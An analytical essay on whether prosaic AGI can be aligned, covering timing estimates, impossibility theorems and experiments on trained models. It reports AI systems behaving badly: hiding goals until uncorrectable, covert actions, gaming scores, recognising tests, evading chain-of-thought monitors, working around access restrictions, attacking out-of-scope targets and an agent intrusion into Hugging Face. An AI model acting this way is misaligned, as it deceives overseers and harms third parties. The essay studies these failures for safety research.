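Even if the sceptics are right that something is missing, researchers may find it soon. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates how soon using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted so far. The transformer is nine years old, so by this rule the next discovery of that size is about nine years away. For a discovery as important as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the estimate is sixteen years.

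Those are medians, and the early part of the range matters more for planning. One simple version of the rule says that if t years have passed since the last such discovery, the probability that no other arrives in the next s years is

t / (t + s)

To find when the chance of a discovery reaches 25%, we set the probability of no discovery to 0.75, which gives s = t/3. That is three years for an advance like the transformer and a little over five for one like deep learning, close to the essay's estimates of three and five.

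The essay gives further reasons to expect little delay. More researchers join as the easy discoveries run out, which has tended to keep the time between advances roughly constant. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computing power for the next idea already exists. Companies also have little reason to risk a new paradigm while the current one still improves with scale. If progress stopped, according to the essay, there would be a few months of confusion while companies tried the proposals they already have.

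The method is crude because it infers the rate of major discoveries from the time since the last one. It also assumes that the next major discovery will be the one AGI needs, but a discovery could be as important as the transformer and still not help with continual learning. If AGI requires two independent discoveries and each has a 25% chance of arriving within three years, the probability of getting both in that time is about 6%.

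The argument is mainly about timing and doesn't change the probability of prosaic AGI. If the missing idea arrives in 2029 and leads to AGI, the sceptics will have been right that a new idea was needed but wrong to think this gave everyone more time. That could be bad for academic safety work, because little time would be left and less of the existing research would still be relevant.

How much current safety research would remain relevant under a new paradigm depends on how closely the new systems are related to current ones. The essay compares AI methods to an evolutionary tree, on which all chatbots are close relatives. According to the essay, AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. If so, research on how deep networks in general learn bad habits from training might remain relevant, while tools for inspecting a particular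 part of a transformer might not.

Some research tries to explain what individual parts of a network do. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* worried that if AI moved to a very different design, such as networks that imitate the electrical spikes of brain cells, researchers in this area would have to build entirely new sets of tools and perhaps discard some of their methods.

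### Updating on the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a credence. Suppose someone starts with a 30% credence that current methods can reach AGI without a qualitatively new idea, which is odds of 3 to 7. She then judges that the progress of 2025 and 2026 was three times as likely if current methods suffice as if they don't. Multiplying her odds by this factor of three, called the *likelihood ratio*, gives 9 to 7, a credence of 9/16, or about 56%. These figures are illustrative.

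People agree on the arithmetic and can usually state their priors, but they disagree, mainly about the likelihood ratio, because it depends on what each side would have predicted. Suppose everyone agrees that this much progress had a 90% probability if current methods suffice. An optimist might say that if current methods don't suffice, progress should have slowed by now, so this much progress had only a 30% probability, which gives the ratio of three.

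A sceptic who thinks the missing ability is continual learning would answer that benchmarks hardly test it, and that models would have kept improving at mathematics and short programming tasks whether or not they could learn on the job. She might therefore put the probability of the same progress at 75% even if scaling falls short of AGI. Applying the same rule to the same results, she gets a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.75 = 1.2, and her credence rises only from 30% to 34%.

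| Probability of the evidence if current methods fall short (illustrative) | Likelihood ratio | Credence after starting from 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.09 | 10 | 81% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 56% |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 30% |

The four measures are also correlated, because all the results come from a few models with much the same training, and companies put effort into whatever prominent benchmarks measure. Counting each measure as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of three would therefore overstate the update, raising the credence from 30% to 97%. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on three of the measures are weaker evidence than three unrelated discoveries would be.

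Progress did not stall in 2025, so sceptics who expected it to should substantially raise their probability that scaling current methods reaches AGI. Sceptics who had always said that LLMs would pass every short test but still fail at long, open-ended work have much less reason to change their minds. That position is easy to claim afterwards, so it deserves more credit when someone wrote it down in advance.

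Better evidence would come from tasks where the two sides predict different results. For example, a company could give an AI system a job for a year and see whether it improves from experience as a human employee would, without the developers retraining it. Success would be surprising if continual learning requires a new idea, so even a sceptic would assign it a large likelihood ratio.

On the evidence as of 2026, a credence well above Christiano's minimum of 10% seems reasonable. He was considering AGI built without any new idea about intelligence, and systems roughly like those he described have kept improving in the decade since. The case for a credence as high as Metaculus's 95% is much weaker, because the Metaculus question is broader and the measures that have risen fastest are the least informative about learning over months.

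### Why prosaic AGI could be worth working on anyway

Christiano argued that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, a conclusion that didn't require a high credence in prosaic AGI. He was answering people who thought it was impossible to do useful work before knowing what powerful AI would look like. If prosaic AGI is plausible, he argued, researchers may already know roughly what it will look like. They would learn more by building it, which might make them several times more efficient, but he didn't expect this to take them from having no idea how to align it to understanding how.

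Researchers in 2016 did not know which network design or training method an AGI would use. Christiano thought that existing alignment proposals hardly depended on such details, and he put a limit on the cost of not knowing them. Even if each possibility required a completely different approach to alignment, knowing the right one in advance would speed up the work by at most

1 / (probability of the most likely possibility)

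Suppose there are four possible designs with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A team that works only on the first has a 40% chance of doing useful work. If it knew the right design, all of its work would be useful, an improvement of 1/0.4 = 2.5 times. The gain is smaller if some of what the team learns about one design also applies to the others.

The limit is less reassuring when there are many possible designs. If the most likely one had a probability of only 2%, knowing the design could make the work fifty times as productive. Christiano replied that the details most likely to matter are large-scale design decisions, and that there are relatively few of those to choose from.

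Suppose a researcher assigns a 30% probability to prosaic AGI, and her current work would be worthless in every other case. Knowing what kind of AGI is coming would multiply the expected value of her work by at most 3.3, assuming she could work equally productively on whichever kind it was. She might still prefer to start now, since waiting for the answer could use up most of the time available for the research.

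Christiano also argued that the work would have some value even if AGI isn't prosaic. He thought any AGI will probably use many of the same techniques as a prosaic one, so the problems those techniques cause will need solving anyway. He also thought that working with a concrete model is one of the best ways to make progress, even for someone who is certain that thinking about AI will still change in at least one major way. This part of his argument matters most for university research, because it means the transfer share need not fall to zero if AGI isn't prosaic.

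His last reason is that alignment research matters more if AGI comes soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, and that AGI is more likely to be prosaic if it comes soon. Christiano guessed that an hour of work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later.

This can raise the priority of prosaic AGI well above its probability. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of coming soon and an 80% chance of coming later, and that its chance of being prosaic is 60% if it comes soon and 20% if it comes later. The overall probability of prosaic AGI is then 0.12 + 0.16 = 28%. If work counts ten times as much in the early case, prosaic AGI accounts for (1.2 + 0.16)/(2 + 0.8), or about 49%, of the total importance. The result depends heavily on the factor of ten, which is Christiano's; the other numbers are illustrative.

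Christiano considered whether alignment might be so easy that early research would be wasted. He thought that in that case researchers should be able to solve the problem quickly, or at least find a candidate solution, and then move on.

The commenter who worried about inspection tools disagreed with the priority. He expected scaled-up deep learning to be part of AGI but thought some pieces were missing, and he wanted people to look for them. He argued that alignment work on current methods was no longer very neglected, because companies and academics were doing so much of it, and that the AI safety community had also moved toward it and away from agent foundations.

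His objection is compatible with most of what Christiano wrote. Prosaic AGI can be the most important case to prepare for and still be a poor choice for the next researcher if thousands of others are already working on it. In 2016 very few people were, so importance and neglectedness both favoured research on it. A funder today has to consider the two separately, and a high credence in prosaic AGI is only evidence that the research is important, not that it is neglected.

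## What "alignable" means, and the arguments that such systems are not

Several researchers argue that nobody can align prosaic AGI, and some offer proofs. But "alignable" has at least four meanings, and an argument that prosaic AGI is not alignable in one sense may not apply to the others.

### Four readings of the word

The weakest claim is that an aligned system is possible in principle. A neural network is a very long list of numbers, and this claim is true if some setting of those numbers would produce an AGI that reliably acts as people intend, even if nobody knows how to find that setting.

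A stronger claim is that people can find such a system before someone deploys a dangerous one. That depends on how long they have, how many of them work on the problem and whether they can learn from their mistakes.

A stricter reading of "alignable" also requires that an aligned system cost little more than an unaligned one, because an expensive solution may go unused even if it arrives in time. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, guessed that making an AGI trustworthy would plausibly add two years to its development. A company three years ahead of its rivals could accept that delay, but one only six months ahead would have to let them overtake it or persuade them to wait. Christiano expected agreements to wait to be fragile, because anyone who skimped on safety would gain an economic advantage.

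The remaining reading of "alignable" sets a lower standard. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that we should expect no more of AGI than of well-behaved people and trained animals. An agent is aligned to a bounded degree if almost everyone it affects finds its behaviour acceptable almost all the time. This standard is more demanding than it sounds. An error rate of one in a million would be superb for a nurse, but at that rate an AI that makes a billion decisions a day would make a thousand bad ones daily. If its copies share a fault, they may also all fail at once.

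Someone can consistently be confident that alignment is possible in principle and doubt that people will manage it in time. Suppose a researcher gives 95% to the claim that aligned prosaic AGI is possible. She thinks that if it is, people have a 3.7% chance each year of working out how to build it. Her credence that they will do so within T years is

0.95 × (1 − 0.963^T)

| Years until someone deploys a dangerous system (illustrative) | Credence that people find an aligned one first |
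| --- | --- |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 50 | 81% |
| 200 | 95% |

If she expects dangerous systems in ten years, she assigns 95% to the claim about principle and 30% to the claim about time. Yudkowsky has expressed a similar combination of views. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes him as saying that he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances with 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failing.

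Estimates that omit the deadline are hard to compare. Yampolskiy also quotes Baumann, who put the chance of successful alignment at about 80%, and a pessimist who gave humanity about a 1% chance of solving the problem within 20 years. Baumann set no deadline and meant alignment in a narrow sense, whereas the pessimist had a fully automated system in mind, so their disagreement is smaller than the gap between their estimates.

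A funder choosing between research projects mainly needs the credence about time. Most of the formal arguments concern principle.

### Why no program can check every other program

The best-known impossibility argument is about verification. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether running that program will harm people, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem.

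The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. Suppose a program called Halt could. Someone could then write a program called Contrary, which reads a program's code and uses Halt to predict whether that program stops when given its own code as input. Contrary runs forever if Halt predicts that the program will stop, and stops otherwise. When Contrary is given its own code, it does the opposite of what Halt predicts, which contradicts the assumption that Halt is always right, so Halt cannot exist.

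The proof about harm then takes five steps.

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world so that this part is harmless, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches the harmful part only if T stops, so it harms people exactly when T stops on I.
4. Give the new program to Harm. The answer reveals whether T stops on I.
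5. Since this works for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. The proof is nearly the same, except that step 2 replaces the harmful action with the behaviour of any program that has the property. If a program that runs forever without output already has the property, the proof uses the opposite property. "Always gives answers its users would approve of" is a non-trivial property, so no program can test for it in every case.

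*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes the step from programs to machines, arguing that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral or contained. Deciding this therefore isn't necessarily impossible. But even if Alfonseca and colleagues are right, their theorem leaves developers many options.

### Why one program can still be provably safe

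Rice's theorem implies that every checker fails on some program, but that program may be different for each checker. Anyone who can read the code of a program that prints the date and stops can prove that it is harmless. Developers also choose which program to build, so they need only a design they can analyse, not a method for judging every possible program.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. It proposes starting with a few components proved to be aligned and combining them only by operations that preserve alignment, which yields infinitely many systems that are aligned by construction.

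Ordinary neural networks already avoid the halting problem, since each answer takes a fixed amount of computation. If the input is L bits long, someone could in principle check the output for all 2^L inputs, but this is impractical even for short inputs. An input of 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text, has around 10^90 possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

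An easier method is to check each output and replace any bad one with something harmless. Melo and colleagues show that the combined system then always meets the checking program's standard of alignment. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing that program. Nobody has written a test for whether a business plan is good for humanity, although simpler properties, such as whether a probability lies between 0 and 1, are easy to check.

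*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of that paper, adds that a system whose alignment is decidable may still be misaligned. It also warns that a guarantee about one answer may not hold when developers run a language model in a loop, as they do to build an agent. Limiting the number of steps makes alignment decidable again, but someone still has to judge the whole sequence of steps.

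The requirement that operations preserve alignment is also hard to meet. Christiano proposed building a strong AI out of many weaker trusted ones, and Yudkowsky objected that combining them might not preserve their alignment. If good people follow rules to operate the parts of a computer, and none of them understands the program it is running, their goodness does not make the program good. The construction by Melo and colleagues works only with operations that preserve alignment, and nobody has supplied them for anything close to AGI.

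Alfonseca and colleagues think that verifying restricted programs doesn't help with superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Engineers do verify such programs, for example in train scheduling, but a superintelligence would have to be able to run any program and take the state of the world as its input. This is a good reason to expect verification to be very hard, but it doesn't make it impossible. A machine that can run any program may still have provable limits, as when a computer with no network connection can never send an email.

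In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the argument to AI that rewrites itself. He concedes that people can verify one fixed system at one moment. His theorem is that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can be certified permanently, and that such a system is no longer general.

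The theorem has the same gap as before. No algorithm can judge every possible self-modification, but developers could build a system that rejects any change without a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this gives up some generality. Perhaps, but an AGI that rejects some improvements could still match humans across nearly all cognitive work. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly uses theorems by Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. But people can prove that a chess program will make only legal moves, even though they can't predict which ones.

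### What Wolf and colleagues prove about language models

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back. This result is much closer to current practice.

They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text. One is well behaved. The other is ill behaved and has a small weight, α, before anyone enters a prompt. Every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the ill-behaved source has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. A further quantity, β, measures how easy it is to tell the two sources apart from each new sentence. Under these assumptions, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any positive ε, with a length in sentences of

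(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof works like Bayes' rule. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved source multiplies the odds that the text comes from that source by about e^β. Wolf and colleagues estimate from their experiments that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 and that β is between 5 and 20. At the low end of both ranges, the odds start at about 1 to 66 million and each sentence multiplies them by about 148. After four sentences, they favour the ill-behaved source by about 7 to 1. With ε = 0.1, the formula guarantees success within five sentences.

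More training of the same sort helps little. Making the ill-behaved source a million times rarer would raise the guaranteed length from five sentences to eight. Picking the best-behaved of a thousand answers from the model would add less than two sentences. Refusals help somewhat more in a conversation, because each one is well-behaved text that the attacker has to outweigh.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. The model's weights must stay fixed while it answers, so the theorem doesn't cover methods that adjust its internal workings as it runs. The ill-behaved source must stay bad in every context and remain distinguishable from the other source. The attacker must also be able to enter a long enough prompt. If training removed the bad behaviour entirely, α would be zero and the theorem wouldn't apply.

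Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem is about people who set out to make a model misbehave. It casts doubt on bounded alignment, since "almost always acceptable" is hard to achieve when hostile users can choose the inputs. It has less bearing on whether an AGI would turn against people using it normally. A developer could also put a filter outside the model, which is roughly what Melo and colleagues recommend.

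Some of the "limits" in this literature do not imply that alignment is impossible. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates how much a model's behaviour can improve for a given amount of change from the original model, and finds that a simple method already comes close to the best possible result.

### Yampolskiy's conflict between safety and control

Yampolskiy argues more broadly that no advanced AI can be both completely safe and completely under human control. He describes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting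 for an order, because it has concluded that exercise would do him good.

Yampolskiy uses a paradox to argue against explicit control: an AI ordered to disobey can't comply, because obeying the order would violate it. He argues that delegated control fails because the AI makes the decisions instead of people. He regards the other two kinds of control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

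The paradox proves very little, because a car that can't make sense of "Disobey!" can ignore it and harm nobody. The conflict over malicious orders is more serious. If an AI refuses them, its users have lost some control, and if it obeys them, other people aren't safe. However, banks have the same problem with their vaults and deal with it by deciding who may open them. Yampolskiy has shown that "acts as people intend" is incomplete until someone specifies which people.

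Minai also argues that complete alignment is impossible in principle. He says an AGI needs autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning to be useful, and that the same abilities would let it deceive and do harm. But surgeons also have skills that would let them do harm, and most of them can be trusted. His stronger point is that an agent that keeps learning might lose the good values it started with. Whether it would depends on the particular system, so an argument from principle can't settle it.

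Neither author rules out an AI that is safe enough. Yampolskiy accepts that a compromise between autonomy and control could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk, but elsewhere in the same paper he denies that partial safety is enough when humanity's survival is at stake. He is right that "safe enough" would have to mean very safe, because a system with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have about a 39% chance of causing one over 50 years.

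### Yudkowsky and Soares's case against current methods

The most influential case against aligning AI built by current methods comes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, who think that people will probably fail with the methods and time they have. Their case isn't a proof. Yudkowsky has written that when he calls the problem impossible, he means that he can't see a way to solve it.

They start from the fact that training selects behaviour, not goals. Yudkowsky gives the example of asking an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Developers can easily test whether the program works, so they can train the AI to write programs that do. But the program might also use the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals and still pass the test. Nobody knows how to write a test for "solves the cube and does nothing else". Similarly, an AI that wants to help people may behave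 identically throughout training to one that wants something else but has learned that helping earns high scores.

An AI with unintended goals and a good understanding of its situation would have reason to behave well while its developers could still retrain it or switch it off, so a failure may first appear when nobody can correct it. Developers would then learn almost nothing about whether the AI was aligned by testing it while it was weak. For example, if a misaligned system passes a test 99% of the time and an aligned one always passes, a pass favors alignment by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01, which barely changes anyone's credence.

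Engineers usually cope with problems they don't understand by trying, failing and trying again. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this won't work with an AI powerful enough to take control, because nobody would be in a position to try again after a failure. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 67% with five independent attempts, but only 20% with one.

The first part of this argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how likely bad goals are. Many goals fit the same behaviour, but training might still tend to produce the intended ones, just as children usually learn the right meaning of a word from only a few examples. The second part assumes that the AI can recognise when it is safe to misbehave and that its developers can't look inside it. Experiments on trained models can partly test these assumptions.

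Christiano agrees that training an AI to do one thing can produce an AI that also pursues another. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he proposed having a smarter AI oversee each weaker one, with access to its internal workings, and searching separately for situations in which the weaker AI was likely to behave badly. He said both were hard problems but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. If the oversight worked, it would weaken the second part of the argument most, because the overseer could detect unintended goals before the AI acted on them.

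### Whether Christiano's reply applies to the deadline

Christiano's general reply is that nobody should be confident the problem is infeasible. To say it can't be solved is to make a claim about every solution anyone might ever think of, so one success would refute it. He compared this to claiming that nobody can break into a particular computer system, and thought no existing argument for infeasibility was nearly rigorous enough to be compelling.

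The comparison also counts against optimists, because calling a particular system aligned is a claim about every situation it might face, and one failure would refute it. Christiano's argument is a reason to doubt proofs that no solution exists, but it doesn't make any proposed solution more credible.

The reply is convincing as an argument about what is possible in principle. Yudkowsky makes the same argument about "friendly" AI in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, comparing the pessimists to people who declared that nobody could build a flying machine. He adds that the problem is more likely to be solvable but go unsolved because nobody gets round to it in time.

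That is a forecast about what a limited number of people will do in a limited time, and such forecasts can deserve high confidence. For example, we don't need to examine every possible cure to be almost certain that nobody will cure every cancer by next Christmas.

The number of possible solutions still matters a little. If researchers try 100 approaches that succeed or fail independently, each with a 1% chance of working in time, the chance that at least one works is 63%. Yudkowsky and Soares have given a reason to think that the approaches are not independent, because any that rely on training may fail for the same reason. If there is a 70% chance that a common obstacle defeats all 100 approaches, and each still has a 1% chance overall, the chance that at least one works falls to 29%.

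Christiano, as quoted by Yampolskiy, has also argued that clean algorithmic problems are usually either solvable within ten years or provably impossible, so early failures are weak evidence of difficulty. If alignment isn't a clean problem, he expects it to be a long list of fairly easy tasks that need a concerted effort. He told Yudkowsky that his own work felt like continuous progress and that he didn't think the problems were hard in the way that P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science, is hard.

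This evidence is relevant but weaker than his argument about principle. Ten years after his 2016 essay, nobody has a generally accepted solution or a proof that none exists, which by his own rule suggests that the problem is messy. Many easy tasks can also take longer than the time available, especially if some can't begin until AGI is nearly here.

Christiano added that it would be extremely valuable to prove that aligning prosaic AGI is infeasible. People would know that they couldn't build AGI first and catch up on alignment afterwards, so they would have to coordinate to avoid building it. He thought strong evidence would make coordination more likely, since nobody wants an unaligned AGI. Even a failed attempt to align prosaic AGI might show why the problem is so difficult.

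That benefit also depends on what "alignable" means. Mathematicians could conceivably prove that no system of a certain kind is aligned, but nobody can prove that people will run out of time. The evidence for the second claim would be failed methods and missed deadlines, and companies with money at stake could always reply that the next method will work. Demonstrating a specific failure in widely used systems would probably help coordination more than another theorem about arbitrary programs.

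Another difference is that research can change the credence about time but not the one about principle. If more researchers raised the annual chance of a solution in the earlier example from 3.7% to 4.5%, the ten-year credence would rise from 30% to 35%, while the 200-year credence would stay at about 95%.

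## What experiments on trained models say about alignability

Researchers can use existing models to test parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about unintended, hidden goals, but none of these models is an AGI. A result should therefore change a credence only to the extent that the result is more likely if people can align prosaic AGI in time than if they can't.

### Narrow training with broad effects

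In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class, so it depended on what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

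Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that extra training on a narrow task makes a model broadly misaligned, but more so on some questions than others. They tried different learning schedules for one such task and found no strong run that learned the task as well while staying better aligned. They could also use a model's internal activity before the extra training to predict how well aligned its later answers to particular questions would be.

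This result supports the claim that training can instil more than developers intended. It also gives optimists some hope, because good behaviour may spread from a few examples in the same way. OpenAI relies on something similar when it trains models on varied examples of how its principles apply, hoping that the models' judgement will carry over to new situations. Since both sides can explain the result, its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

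### Training away a known fault

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tried to train two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, not to act covertly, for example by lying to the people in charge or withholding information from them. The models learned written principles against such behaviour and practised reasoning about those principles before acting. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues report that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, in tests that differed from the training.

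That is about a thirtyfold reduction, but the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer, so some of the improvement may disappear when a model thinks nobody is testing it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design the training. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten faults, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). In the main experiment, they tried to correct these faults in small open models. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, checked the model's scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again, repeating this process for up to 48 hours.

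The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore counts as 60%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so failing any one of them sharply lowers a method's overall score. A method that scores 90%, 90% and 1% gets about 20% overall, compared with about 60% under an ordinary average.

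The best methods achieved 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), 82% for deception, 41% for power seeking and 26% for sycophancy. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Training against only one benchmark did not generalise.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers also proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' methods beat the researchers' best ideas on all seven. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

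A smaller experiment is more relevant to AGI because the weaker model corrected the stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on Epoch's index, wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, using only about 2,400 examples. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% of the gap in the released Opus 4.8. However, a two-point lead equals only six or seven weeks of progress at the recent rate of about 16 points a year, and an AGI could be much further ahead of its supervisor.

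The experiments covered only faults that researchers already knew how to measure, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance, and may have missed other cases.

Yudkowsky and Soares never denied that developers can train away behaviour they can measure. Suppose, for illustration, that this much success had a 95% probability if people can align AGI in time and a 75% probability if they can't. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.3, which would raise a credence in alignability from 50% to 56%.

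### The newest models

Companies publish a *system card* with each major model that describes how they tested it and what risks they found. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures below come from OpenAI's own tests, except the one on data labels, which comes from Apollo.

| Behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
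| --- | --- | --- |
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions from a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| Received a flag for severe misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

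OpenAI wrote the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model on them. It says it did not train Astra specifically for the planted-target test either, although it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. These tests are therefore evidence that good behaviour generalised at least a little.

The simulated coding work is the closest to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to earlier models and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each do the next step. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. In one flagged case, Astra used a service's credential without asking permission.

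But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by having a monitor judge the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before acting. It also found that Astra includes less incriminating information there, so some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The tests that count actions don't have this problem.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet use, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra considered what was in scope but often went ahead anyway.

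The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so Astra could be less willing to attack and still succeed more often. This matters for AGI because alignment has to improve faster than the potential harm from each failure grows.

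Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. The model is also much less likely than other recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it has been given. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release to study how it might affect AI research, but did not try to assess its alignment.

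We would expect steady improvement if alignment is tractable. We would also expect some improvement if it isn't, because companies train against the faults they find and customers prefer models that follow instructions. Again as an illustration, if these results had a probability of 70% when alignment is tractable and 50% when it isn't, the likelihood ratio would be 1.4.

### Failures outside the laboratory

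In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored.

Nobody has reported that the agents had a hidden long-term plan. OpenAI attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding to overeagerness and to models treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. This is less sinister than a plot to take control, but it fits the argument that training selects for success on the task and doesn't reliably teach a model where to stop.

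A low failure rate for one agent working alone doesn't guarantee a low rate for a large group, because copies of a model can share a fault and influence each other. If the 1,200 agents had each joined independently with a probability of 1%, about 12 would have joined.

Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the incident. That is reassuring about the products but not about alignment, since an aligned model would not have needed the safeguards. OpenAI developed the planted-target test in response to the incident, and Astra's result on it suggests that developers can learn from failures they survive.

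The lesson may not have carried over to the next model. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests did catch the problem before release, as they should. But if each new model can lose the good behaviour of the last, alignment progress is less cumulative than Astra's system card suggests.

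Anthropic also became less confident after incidents in cybersecurity tests, and raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 keeps the assessment at "low" despite the record audit scores.

Incidents like these were fairly likely even if people will eventually align AGI, because new technologies often fail in early use. If we put their probability at 60% in that case and 85% otherwise, the likelihood ratio is about 0.7.

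### Models that recognise tests

Passing a test is weak evidence of alignment if the model recognises the test. Suppose an aligned model always behaves well, while a misaligned one misbehaves in 30% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. If the misaligned model recognises no tests, it has only a 3% chance of passing all ten of a set of ten, so ten passes favour alignment by about 35 to 1. The ratio falls to about 5 to 1 if it recognises half of the tests, and to less than 1.2 to 1 if it recognises 95%.

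The newest models often recognise that they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo had only three days for testing, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

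Apollo may be slightly too cautious. Suppose Astra were as willing as GPT-5.6 Sol to falsify data labels but behaved well whenever it recognised a test. It would have had to recognise at least 99.5% of the runs as tests to reduce the falsification rate from 36% to 0.17%. That is about twice the highest rate at which it mentioned being evaluated. Either Astra is less willing to falsify labels, or it recognises far more tests than it mentions. The second explanation is possible because models do not write down everything that influences them.

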